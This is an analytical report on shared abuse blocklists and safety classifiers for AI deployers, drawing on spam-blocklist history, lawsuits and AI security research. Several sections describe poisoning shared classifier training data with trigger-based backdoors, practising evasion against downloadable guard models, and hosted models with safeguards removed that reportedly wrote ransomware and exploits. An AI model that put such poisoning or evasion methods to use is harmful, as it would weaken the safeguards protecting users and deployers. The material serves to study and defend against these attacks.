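Dutch banks and insurers address many of these requirements with a shared register of people involved in fraud and other serious incidents. The national data-protection authority has approved the protocol for using it. An employee who checks an applicant sees only whether there is a match. If there is one, the company's security department must contact the institution that made the entry before the company decides what to do. Large model hosts could follow the same procedure, but most small deployers have no security department to make or answer these inquiries.

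## False reports, evasion and shared blind spots

Leaving prompts out of abuse reports protects users but makes false reports harder to detect. The recipient may not know whether the sender is a real deployer. Attackers can also corrupt a shared classifier's training data or use a downloaded copy to practise evading it.

### Five reports from five fake deployers

Suppose every member of a sharing group blocks any customer reported by five deployers. Someone who wants to harm a competitor can register five deployers, which may take only five email addresses and five rented servers, and report the competitor from each. If each registration costs $10, the attack costs $50, and the same five identities can then report thousands of other customers. Requiring 50 reports would raise the cost to only $500, and nearly every honest warning would fail to trigger a block, since few abusers are noticed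 by 50 deployers.

The group could charge more to join. A $1,000 deposit would raise the price of five fake deployers to $5,000, but few hobbyists would pay it. It would be better to let anyone read the list for free and ask for a deposit only from deployers who want their reports to count. The group also has to expel false reporters quickly. If a $10 identity gets 10,000 false reports accepted before it is expelled, each report costs the attacker a tenth of a cent. Prakash, who created Vipul's Razor, similarly told Haskins that a reputation system has to react fast enough to make it too expensive for spammers to keep registering new domains.

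Another defence is vouching, where existing members introduce new ones, as on Fediseer. The group can then treat all the deployers that one member introduced as a single source, so reports from five fake deployers with the same sponsor count as one. But an honest hobbyist may not know any members.

### Weighting reporters by their record

Razor gives more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. Its trust system started with a few trusted reporters, including Prakash and some early users. When trusted reporters agree on whether a message is spam, the system selects a few people who reported it correctly and gives each a point. It takes one or more points from selected people who disagreed. People who collect enough points become trusted and help decide who else becomes trusted. Prakash argued that the system gets harder to cheat over time, because a spammer must report spam correctly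 to become trusted and must outvote a growing number of trusted users.

Razor's makers published few details of the calculation, but Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, set out a full algorithm of the same kind. Each user has a trust score *T* between 0 and 1, which starts at 0 for a new user:

- If the user is among the first to report a message that the community then identifies as spam, *T* becomes *T* + α(1 − *T*). This can happen only once per period, such as a day.
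- If the user reports known spam as legitimate, *T* becomes *T* − β*T*. This happens every time.

The filter adds up the scores of the trusted users who have reported a message and treats the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. With α = 0.1, a new user has a score of 0.1 after one good day, 0.65 after ten and 0.90 after 22. With β = 0.9, one bad report cuts that score to 0.09, and the user needs 21 good days to get back to 0.90.

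If users become trusted at a score of 0.9 and the filter requires a total trust score of 5, an attacker needs six accounts and 22 days of good behaviour. The accounts can earn trust at the same time, and a spammer can easily be the first to report their own spam. Zheleva and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding a random selection of early reporters.

They also simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users made up half of those reporting each day and reported spam correctly 30% of the time.

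| α | β | Malicious share of the trusted group | Share of honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

Making trust slow to gain and quick to lose kept these attackers out, but it also excluded about a fifth of honest users. Patient attackers, who always reported correctly, still joined the trusted group even under the strictest settings, though they stayed below 20% of it. That is close to their 15% share of all accounts, so the scoring mostly delays them. The number of accounts they can open still matters, so entry costs remain useful.

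This algorithm lowers trust in users only when they say that spam is legitimate, so someone who reports everything as spam may never lose any. It is still safer for email than it would be for model deployers, for two reasons. First, false reports do limited damage in email because an attacker would have to receive and report much the same message as the victim. A deployer can accuse any customer, so a shared list would also need a penalty for false accusations. Second, thousands of people receive the same spam and can contradict a dishonest reporter, but only one deployer may have seen what a customer typed.

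Requiring several trusted reports would help, but it reduces coverage. In data from a large email provider, Zheleva and colleagues found that 34,803 trusted users reported 43.8% of the known spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter. Coverage fell sharply when they required more than one trusted report per campaign.

Judging reporters by whether they agree with the majority can also fail suddenly. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, ignores raters who often disagree with the final result. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran its public code on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. The check worked well when saboteurs made up less than 10% of raters. At about 12%, saboteurs who consistently marked down helpful notes shifted the consensus so far that the check no longer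 filtered them out, and the system stopped publishing helpful notes altogether.

The 12% figure may not apply elsewhere, since the system withheld over 40% of helpful notes in similar simulations with only honest raters. But fake deployers could easily make up that share of a small sharing group. It would take only 14 of them joining 100 honest ones. It would be safer to have someone confidentially check a random sample of reports against the evidence and weight deployers by the results.

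Prakash considered the hijacking of reputable mail servers a more serious threat than fake identities. Similarly, someone who steals a trusted deployer's reporting key immediately gains the reputation that deployer has built, so the group should hold back a member's reports when it suddenly sends far more than usual.

### Poisoned training data

Deployers who pool training examples give attackers a way to change the classifier. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on a method that Anthropic uses in some of its safeguards to keep classifiers up to date. When a new jailbreak gets past the classifier, another model writes variations of it, and the classifier trains on those. The researchers needed only 18 malicious submissions to corrupt up to 1% of a 6,000-example training set for Llama Guard 4.

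The retrained classifier blocked up to 100% of a chosen type of harmless prompt or missed up to 96% of harmful prompts that carried the attacker's chosen signal, depending on the attacker's aim. One version flagged every harmless question written in HTML, the code behind web pages, but almost none in other formats. If such prompts made up 1% of a deployer's traffic, the overall false-positive rate would rise by only about one percentage point. Another version blocked 95% of harmless prompts that mentioned ChatGPT but less than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini, so a company could use such an attack against a competitor.

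*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) found a similar pattern in chat models that many participants trained together. In the simulations, 1% to 20% of participants were malicious and made the shared model refuse chosen topics, while the model's overall safety score stayed high.

Adding more honest data to a shared pool may not protect against poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One hundred malicious documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase, even though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of malicious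 examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned chat models. These weren't safety classifiers, but the results suggest that deployers should worry about how many examples one contributor can add, even if the percentage is tiny.

In federated training, the damage malicious participants can do depends heavily on how the server combines everyone's parameter changes. *SafeLM* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger worked 91.3% of the time with plain averaging. Its own system, which uses the median of the changes instead, reduced this to 6.8% when 20% of participants were malicious. A few extreme values can shift an average far more than a median.

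Defences tend to look better in their developers' tests than in tests by others. *XFED* (2026) tested new attacks on an existing defence, SignGuard, using a dataset of shopping records. Its measure of damage rose from 22 when 5% of participants were malicious to 73 when 20% were, at which point the model was nearly unusable.

Deployers can partly protect themselves by comparing each new version of a classifier with the old one before they switch. The comparison should use their own harmless traffic and show results separately by subject and format, because an average could hide a narrow attack. They should also keep the old version so they can go back to it if needed.

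### Practising against a public filter

An abuser can download a shared classifier and try any number of wordings without risking an account. If a wording passes, the chance that a deployer using the same classifier and settings will catch it may be close to zero, far below the 0.2 assumed in the earlier estimate of the gains from pooling.

Outside tests suggest that guard models (safety classifiers) often do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten downloadable models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public test sets and only 33.8% on new ones. Its training data may have included the public prompts. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts. Two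 of the models could be led to write harmful content instead of blocking it.

A guard model's strength also depends on the attack. In tests reported in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter guard model cut one automated attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the first's search budget. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes guard models that, even without an attack, judge a response differently when only its phrasing changes.

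Supporters of open classifiers argue that openness lets more people find and fix flaws, and there is some evidence for both claims. The comparison of ten guard models revealed a weakness that a developer's score on public test sets would have hidden. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that retraining an open guard model cut misses on known attack types from about 69% to about 1%.

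But a fix helps only the deployers who install it. Many won't, judging by the outdated Ollama servers, and abusers can learn from a published fix which attacks still work against those who don't. None of these studies compared a public classifier with a secret version of the same one, so they don't show how much protection secrecy would add.

Without an open classifier, small deployers would often have none, which is a reason to keep classifiers open even if abusers can practise evading them. Deployers can make that practice less useful by setting their own thresholds and adding a small private check based on their own traffic. Their software should also install updates by default, provided it tests each new version first.

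### When one mistake repeats everywhere

If every deployer runs the same classifier, a wording that gets past one of them gets past all of them. Researchers call this reliance on a single system algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting only one crop. But using many different classifiers isn't always safer, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are 20 hosts, and each host's classifier misses 10% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones:

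| Chance that | All hosts share one classifier | Each host's classifier errs independently |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful prompt gets through at one or more hosts | 10% | 88% |
| A harmful prompt gets through at every host | 10% | Practically zero |
| Every host refuses a harmless prompt | 1% | Practically zero |

On average, a harmful prompt gets through at two of the 20 hosts, whether they share a classifier or use different ones. Using different classifiers lets harmless users go to another host after a wrong refusal and prevents one flaw from exposing every host. But it also helps an abuser, who can try all 20 hosts and needs only one to answer. Sharing abuse signals reduces this problem.

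The best-known theoretical result on monoculture comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which models two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that both share. The paper proves that for any level of evaluator accuracy, there is a better algorithm that both firms would rationally choose even though they would hire better people overall with separate evaluators.

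The proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings put different people first, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. With a shared ranking, the second firm gets the next name on the same list, along with any mistakes in that list, while a separate ranking would give it its own first choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) later found that the loss is limited.

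This theorem doesn't transfer directly to filters, because firms compete for candidates, while one host's decision to answer a prompt doesn't stop another host from answering it. The same difference weakens a common defence of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without one. They acknowledge that this fails when each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score. Most filters work that way, so sharing one can increase the number of harmless users whom every host refuses.

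Their other arguments apply better. A single algorithm is easier to audit, and one that combines several others can perform at least as well as they do separately. They are unsure whether such a combination is practical in hiring, but a deployer can build one by running two classifiers and blocking any prompt that either one flags.

How much the second classifier helps depends on whether the two miss the same prompts. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful prompts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a prompt with probability

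*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful prompts will both miss 1% if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same prompts. A single better classifier that misses 5% would miss fewer than the pair whenever ρ is above about 0.44. The pair also blocks more harmless prompts. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of them independently, together they flag almost 2%.

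In practice, AI models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent (0.75²⁰). The "practically zero" entries in the table above are therefore too optimistic for real classifiers.

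Combining models from different makers still helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with AI-written software in which doing so improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the choice of programming language or instructions.

Results for safety filters are less encouraging. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an older, weakly protected chat model and couldn't show that any pair failed independently. Much of the overlap came from some harmful requests being easier to elicit than others, whatever the safeguard. Running all seven together also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, when the separate results had predicted 60%. Classifiers can have gaps in common because of their policies too. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust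 Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), several that did well on standard tests struggled with a more detailed policy, and some had F1 scores below 30%. (The paper presents a competing classifier.)

There is no single correct measure of this overlap. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the result depends on what one counts as independent and on which models and questions one includes. The useful figure for a deployer is how often two classifiers miss the same prompts in traffic like its own. If it can't measure that, one well-tested classifier is probably a better choice than two that merely come from different companies.

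### The 2013 attack on Spamhaus

Attackers can also try to take a shared list offline. On 18 March 2013, a flood of traffic overwhelmed Spamhaus's internet connection and made its website unreachable. Spamhaus had recently listed CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting company, whose owner was later convicted for taking part in the attack.

The attackers sent forged requests to more than 30,000 badly configured DNS servers, which then sent much larger replies to Spamhaus. *The DDoS That Knocked Spamhaus Offline (And How We Mitigated It)* (Prince, 2013) reports that this produced about 75 gigabits of traffic per second, although the attackers may have needed to send only about 0.75 themselves.

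Spamhaus asked Cloudflare for help on 19 March. Cloudflare announced the same internet address from 23 data centres, so traffic from each part of the world went to the nearest one. If 75 gigabits per second of attack traffic had split evenly, each centre would have received about 3.3. Spamhaus's website came back, and later peaks of 90 and 120 gigabits per second didn't take it down again.

The attackers then targeted the networks that carried Cloudflare's traffic. *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet* (Prince, 2013) reported that one large network told Cloudflare it had seen more than 300 gigabits per second. The title exaggerated the danger. Techdirt's *Internet Under Attack* agreed with critics that the attack had probably not threatened the internet as a whole, and Prince told Internet News, in *Spamhaus DDoS Attack Doesn't Take Site, CloudFlare CDN or the Internet Down*, that the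 congestion was almost entirely in Europe.

The blocklists were less exposed than the website because many volunteer organisations already ran copies of the DNS servers that published them. Deployers of open-weight models could also keep the classifier and the latest list on their own machines, where both would keep working during an attack on the operator. But deployers would stop receiving urgent warnings, and entries would gradually expire. Servers that copy the list would also spread a malicious update as quickly as a good one, so deployers should accept only updates with the operator's digital signature, whichever server they come from.

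## Wrong listings, appeals and legal liability

A digital signature proves that a list came from its operator, but not that everyone on it belongs there. A customer turned away by one company by mistake can complain to that company. But when a thousand hosts turn the customer away because of one shared entry, each host can say it relied on the list, and the list's operator can say the hosts did the blocking.

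### How one wrong entry spreads

Suppose a translator pastes a scam email into a chatbot because a client wants to warn its staff about it. The host's classifier flags the text, and the host reports the translator's phone number to a shared list under "fraud". Other hosts then refuse to open an account for that number. They might say only that they can't verify the translator's details, without mentioning the list.

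Even if the translator finds the list and persuades its operator to remove the entry, the correction reaches hosts at different speeds:

| How a host uses the list | Longest wait after the operator removes the entry |
|---|---|
| Looks up each customer and keeps the reply for 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Downloads the list once a day | 1 day |
| Downloads a merged list once a day, and the merged list copies the original once a week | 8 days |
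| Has copied the entry into its own permanent blocklist | No limit |

An entry can also harm people who haven't been accused of anything. In 2000 the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), the non-profit behind Rand and Vixie's original spam list, listed 256 addresses belonging to the hosting company Media3. Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware (Updated)* objected that there were websites at these addresses, and that blocking a website doesn't stop any spam. MAPS listed them to put pressure on Media3, which, according to Slashdot, it had told to drop certain customers and forbid others from selling software for bulk email. Listing the account that an application has with a host would put similar pressure on the application, and would harm all its users.

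### What RFC 6471 recommends

RFC 6471, *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), is the closest thing email has to a code of practice for blocklists. It came from a research group and isn't a binding standard. Operators may list whatever they like under it, as long as they publish their criteria and keep to them. Even "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator are acceptable if the operator discloses the practice.

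Most of the recommendations would suit a list of AI users or hosts, but several need changes:

| Practice in RFC 6471 | Change for a list of AI users or hosts |
|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for listing and removal, and how broad the listings are | Also name the classifier and policy behind each entry |
| Keep a record of each listing, preferably a public one | Publish records about hosts, but show a person's record only to that person and a reviewer |
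| Let entries expire unless the reason for them persists | Set separate limits: a day or two for addresses, perhaps a few weeks for accounts |
| Offer a private way to request removal, and don't let the list block those requests | Accept appeals from people who have no account with any host |
| Reply within two days if possible and seven at most | Reply the same day when an entry affects a whole application or host |
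| Avoid restricting who may request removal | Check that the person controls the phone number or email address, for example by sending a code |
| Have several administrators if removal isn't automatic | None |
| After a fault, delete even slightly doubtful entries and tell users | Record the classifier's version, so the operator can find every entry it caused |
| Before closing, warn users for a month or more, and never list everyone | Also delete the personal data |

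Lewis and Sergeant also say that operators must not charge for removal.

Expiry matters most for people who never find out they are on a list. If a list adds 100 wrong entries a day and keeps each for 30 days, about 3,000 are in force at any time. A two-day limit reduces that to about 200. Short limits also remove persistent abusers sooner, so they work best for lists that detect abuse quickly. Lewis and Sergeant report that on some automated lists, errors become more common as time passes since the last detection.

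Many spam blocklists are advised to remove any address on request, with "no questions asked". This corrects mistakes quickly, and a list with good spam traps will soon catch a real spammer again. A list of AI users would take longer to catch an abuser again. With the earlier classifier that catches one harmful request in five, an abuser would get an average of four requests through after every removal. To limit this, the operator could grant the first removal at once, delay the second by one day, and double the delay for each removal after that. An abuser would then get five removals in the first 30 days, or about 20 successful requests. Most innocent people would need only one removal, but if the classifier keeps flagging the same innocent person, somebody has to review the case.

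Whoever reviews an appeal may have little evidence to examine, because the list's operator shouldn't normally hold the prompts and the deployer that made the report may be the only one with any evidence. A reasonable rule would be to drop a disputed entry if that deployer doesn't defend it within two days. Some true reports would be dropped because a hobbyist was away, but that seems better than having thousands of hosts act on a report that nobody will defend.

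Corrections also need to reach every copy of an entry. If each entry kept its original reference number when copied, software could cancel all the copies once the original operator withdrew the entry. A host that refuses a customer because of an entry should give the customer that number and be able to make an exception immediately, even if the list hasn't been corrected yet.

### Disputed tests at ORBS

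The Open Relay Behavior-modification System (ORBS), which Alan Brown ran from New Zealand, shows what can happen when a list's operator and the people on it can't agree on fair rules. ORBS listed open relays, mail servers that forward messages for anyone and so help spammers hide where their mail comes from.

To find open relays, ORBS tested other people's servers without permission, sometimes repeatedly. Some administrators complained that the tests delayed their mail or continued after they had asked ORBS to stop. Brown also listed servers that he couldn't test, so administrators who used ORBS to block open relays also blocked servers whose owners had merely refused the test.

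Two New Zealand companies, Xtra and Actrix, blocked the tests and ended up on the list, although they reportedly relayed spam as well. They sued when Brown refused to remove them, and a court forced ORBS to take Xtra off. ORBS closed in 2001, partly because of the lawsuits and partly because of Brown's health and finances. Brown had to sell his internet company to cover his expenses, and he had to state that the two listings had been inappropriate. Other people had kept copies of the data, and several retested the servers and started replacement lists.

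The closure alarmed some administrators. In a 2001 RIPE mailing-list discussion, *Relays, Blacklists, and Laws*, Anders Andersson wrote that he planned to block mail from any internet provider that harassed list operators such as MAPS. Such blocking would punish customers for their provider's decision to go to court.

RFC 6471 requires operators to have a specific reason, such as a complaint, before testing a server, and advises against running automated tests on it more than once every 24 hours. It also notes that there was little agreement on whether unprovoked testing should be allowed at all. The same dispute could arise if deployers tested model hosts by sending them harmful prompts, since each test uses the host's computing power and may break its terms of service. A list could mark a host that refuses testing as "untested" and let the list's users decide how much that matters.

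### The lawsuits against MAPS

The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) was so sure of its right to publish a spam blocklist that it explained on its website how to sue it, hoping to create case law. Several companies did sue, mostly seeking a court order to keep them off the list while the case continued, and the results were mixed.

Yesmail, an email marketing company, won a temporary restraining order in July 2000 that blocked MAPS from blacklisting it, according to Computerworld's *Judge blocks Yesmail.com blacklisting* (2000). MAPS had wanted Yesmail to make people confirm that they had asked for its emails. Another marketer, Exactis, obtained a similar order that November, as InternetNews reported in *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* (2000). Temporary restraining orders last only until a fuller hearing, so they don't establish that a listing was unlawful.

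Media3, which sued MAPS in December 2000, was less successful. In January 2001 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order Media3's removal from the list, partly because the company had not shown that staying on it would cause irreparable injury. Media3 also objected to being called "spam-friendly", but the judge doubted that this was defamatory "because the statement appears to be accurate", as quoted in *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* (McCullagh, 2001). In August 2001 MAPS nevertheless agreed to remove Media3's mail servers in a confidential settlement, according to *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (InternetNews, 2001).

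The polling company Harris Interactive sued both MAPS and companies that used its list, including AOL and Microsoft. A judge denied Harris a restraining order in August 2000, but by early September Microsoft and AOL had both settled and agreed to accept its mail. Chief Marketer's *Split Decision* reported that some of the 12 internet providers in the case restored service even though Harris was still on the list. MAPS removed Harris only in August 2001, in return for a promise to have people confirm their subscriptions. Suing the largest receivers therefore got results about a year sooner than suing the list's operator, but few individual customers of a model host could afford to sue either.

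Neither the Media3 nor the Harris dispute produced a final judgment on whether MAPS could lawfully publish its list.

### From $11.7 million to three dollars

The best-known case against a blocklist did reach a final judgment, but by default, which means that the plaintiff won without having to prove its claims. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, listed e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois. The company sued for defamation (damaging its reputation with false statements) and tortious interference (wrongly disrupting its contracts and business prospects). Spamhaus first argued that the court had no authority over it, then withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself. The court awarded e360 $11,715,000.

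The judge rejected e360's request to suspend Spamhaus's domain name as too broad, because it would also have cut off the organisation's lawful activities. In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default judgment but cancelled the damages and the order against Spamhaus, because an estimate from e360's owner was not enough evidence of the company's losses (FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007)).

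The company then changed its damages estimate to $135 million, to $122 million shortly before trial, and to $30 million in its closing argument. Pinsent Masons' *$11m Spamhaus damages award reduced to $27,000* noted that several of the owner's companies had together made only $332,000 in profit over five years. The trial judge found that the listing had caused three customers to end their contracts and awarded $27,000, one month's income from those customers, plus one dollar for each of the other two claims.

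Both sides appealed. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the Seventh Circuit rejected the $27,000 as well, because e360 had calculated lost revenue instead of lost profit. It ordered a total award of three dollars.

The result was good for Spamhaus, but it doesn't establish that blocklists are lawful. Because of the default, no court decided whether the listing was accurate or whether publishing it was wrongful. Eric Goldman's *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000* argued that Spamhaus had a good defence under a US law that protects filtering, but lost the chance to use it. A large law firm also helped Spamhaus with its appeal for free, and a volunteer with a small list might not get that help.

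### US protection for filters

The law Goldman had in mind is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects online services and their users when they restrict access in good faith to material they consider violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects those who give others the technical means to restrict access to such material, and doesn't mention good faith. A host that applies a blocklist would probably rely on (A), and the list's operator on (B).

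*Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009) tested the second part. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed software that showed advertisements. Kaspersky's security program classified that software as adware and, according to Zango, kept blocking it even when users chose to allow it. Zango sued for interference with its contracts, among other claims. The Ninth Circuit held that Kaspersky was immune because it supplied filtering tools and gave many users access to an update server. Users who disliked its choices could switch to another program.

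Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company could use this immunity to block its competitors secretly. Users who didn't know about the blocking would have no reason to switch filters. Zango argued too late that its software wasn't "objectionable", so the court didn't decide how broadly a filter's maker could interpret that word.

A dispute between two security companies raised that question. Malwarebytes and Enigma had competed since 2008 without flagging each other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" and began to quarantine Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma said the new criteria were an excuse to take its customers. Malwarebytes said the products used deceptive tactics to scare people into downloading them.

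A trial court dismissed Enigma's lawsuit against Malwarebytes because of the *Zango* decision. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal by two votes to one in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). It held that section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. The dissenting judge objected that the law contains no exception for competitors. The ruling left *Zango* in place but limited how broadly companies could interpret it. The majority also rejected Enigma's argument that "otherwise objectionable" covers only sexual or violent material, and suggested that spam and malware could qualify.

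The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2021 the trial court dismissed it again, this time on the merits, and the Ninth Circuit revived it again in June 2023. The majority held that calling a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat" was "more a statement of objective fact than a non-actionable opinion", as quoted by Enigma Software Group (2023). In June 2024 the trial court allowed the claims for false advertising and interference to proceed. No published decision since then appears to address whether Malwarebytes' labels were false or its motives anticompetitive.

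Eric Goldman's *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* predicts that security companies will now avoid flagging one another's products, even when users need the warning. Goldman represented law professors who supported Malwarebytes in the case, but the concern is reasonable, because a company may leave off a label to avoid years of litigation, even if it would eventually win.

### When a list is more than an opinion

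List operators usually say that they only publish an opinion and that each receiver decides what to block. Lewis and Sergeant take this view, and the Seventh Circuit noted in the e360 case that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email". But the court was discussing whether Spamhaus's staff were likely to know how much of e360's mail other companies had blocked, not ruling that list publishers can't be liable.

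The defence is weaker when an entry makes a claim that someone can prove true or false. "We don't recommend this host" is close to an opinion, but "this customer asked for ransomware" is a factual accusation, and a deployer that had deleted the prompts would find it hard to prove. This conflicts somewhat with the earlier advice to give a reason for every entry. Deployers could reduce the risk by describing only what they observed, such as "this classifier flagged five requests under its malware policy". That statement is true even if the classifier was wrong, although it might not protect a deployer that knew the flags were false.

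The separation between the list's operator and the hosts that receive it also matters less if the operator supplies software that automatically blocks everyone on the list. Kaspersky won despite the complaint that users couldn't override its program, but Judge Fisher's concern about hidden blocking would apply. A visible setting that lets each host ignore an entry would make it easier to argue that the host made the decision. That argument is weakest when members promise one another to refuse everyone on the list, because they have agreed to refuse people as well as to share information.

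### Joint refusals and competition law

US competition law restricts group boycotts, which are agreements between competitors not to deal with someone. Having a good purpose doesn't necessarily make a boycott legal. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, even though the manufacturers said they were fighting piracy.

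Courts automatically condemn only some joint refusals to deal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed; otherwise, a court has to weigh the effects on competition. The lack of a hearing didn't determine whether the expulsion was legal, so a good appeals process doesn't guarantee protection against a competition claim, though it may help show that a list has a legitimate purpose.

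Sharing information carries less risk under competition law than agreeing on what to do with it. In a joint statement on cybersecurity in April 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Such information is usually technical, like the signature of a piece of malware, and very different from prices, costs or production plans. The statement should reassure deployers who share jailbreaks or the addresses of attackers, but it is less reassuring for a group that names customers and agrees to refuse them. The Frontier Model Forum's request for clearer guidance in 2026 suggests that AI companies don't regard the matter as settled.

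Harris's case against the internet providers included competition claims. According to InternetNews' *Microsoft, Harris Interactive Reach Anti-Spam Settlement* (2000), Harris accused them of "unfair and arbitrary" blocking. The parties settled, so no court ruled on these claims.

Listing a host is riskier than listing an abusive customer, because many of the list's members may compete with that host. If five large hosts declared a cheaper rival unsafe and routers stopped sending it traffic, the rival could argue that safety was a pretext. Members could defend a listing more easily if they used published tests, applied the same tests to themselves, and kept the host's competitors out of the decision. Each router should decide for itself whether to act on a listing, and members shouldn't use the group to discuss prices or capacity.

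### Open questions for AI deployers

No court appears to have ruled yet on a blocklist or classifier that independent AI deployers share. It is unclear whether Section 230 would apply, because it protects decisions to restrict access to "material". Refusing to generate a harmful answer could count, but refusing to open an account because a phone number is on a list is a decision about a person, who may want the model for something harmless. Decisions about email filtering, such as *Holomaxx v. Microsoft*, are only partly comparable, because they concerned companies that sent unwanted messages to other people.

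The court in *Zango* also relied on users' freedom to choose another filter. At a model host, the host chooses the filter and the customer bears the consequences. If every major host uses the same list, switching hosts doesn't help. Protection is also uncertain for publishers of downloadable classifiers. Kaspersky qualified partly through its online update service, and a classifier that someone downloads once and runs offline has a weaker connection to any server.

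Filtering could also affect a host's liability for what gets through. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for users' posts, partly because it had chosen to moderate them. Congress passed section 230 to overrule that decision, but the relevant protection covers information that someone else provides. A host might lose it if a court treated a model's answer as the host's own speech. A victim could then argue that the host was careless to ignore a warning on a widely used list, and a wrongly refused customer could argue that it was careless to trust the list.

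These US protections don't apply to lawsuits in other countries, where a listed person may also have claims under data-protection law. In England, two people in the email marketing business sued Spamhaus for libel in 2014. Spamhaus failed to get the case thrown out early, but the claimants later dropped it and paid Spamhaus's legal costs.

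## Deployers who do not take part

No deployer has to join a shared filter. An abuser can leave a host that refuses a request and go to one with no filter, or download a model and run it privately. Voluntary sharing may therefore only move misuse elsewhere.

The earlier estimate of the gains from pooling understates this problem, because it assumed that deployers outside the group still catch one harmful request in five. The expected number of successes at one deployer, (1 − *p*)/*p*, is 99 when *p* is 0.01 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, which is the case of a host with no filter. An abuser who finds one such host can stay there, however well the other 999 cooperate. How much pooling helps therefore depends heavily on how easy unfiltered models are to find, what they cost, and whether anyone can put pressure on the hosts that serve them.

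### How easy unfiltered models are to find

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer. The count is rough because it misses altered models that uploaders didn't tag this way and may include several versions of the same model. It also does not measure how many people use these models.

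Some uploaders advertise their models for use in attacks. One claimed that its model had produced working ransomware, password-guessing tools and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Anthropic tested the open-weight model on which this uploader's version and several others are based. The model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone.

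People who want an altered model don't need their own hardware. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that sells hosted access by subscription. At least one router advertises a single interface to altered models from several hosts. Because some routers compete for the customers that others turn away, routers are not always a point of control.

Some users are also preparing for hubs to delete these files. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developer forum, examined a members-only file-sharing archive that listed 33 models on 30 November, 23 of them with their refusals removed. The archive gives members extra credit for sharing a model that has only one remaining copy. All 30 original repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day with no access restrictions, so the archive was only a small backup.

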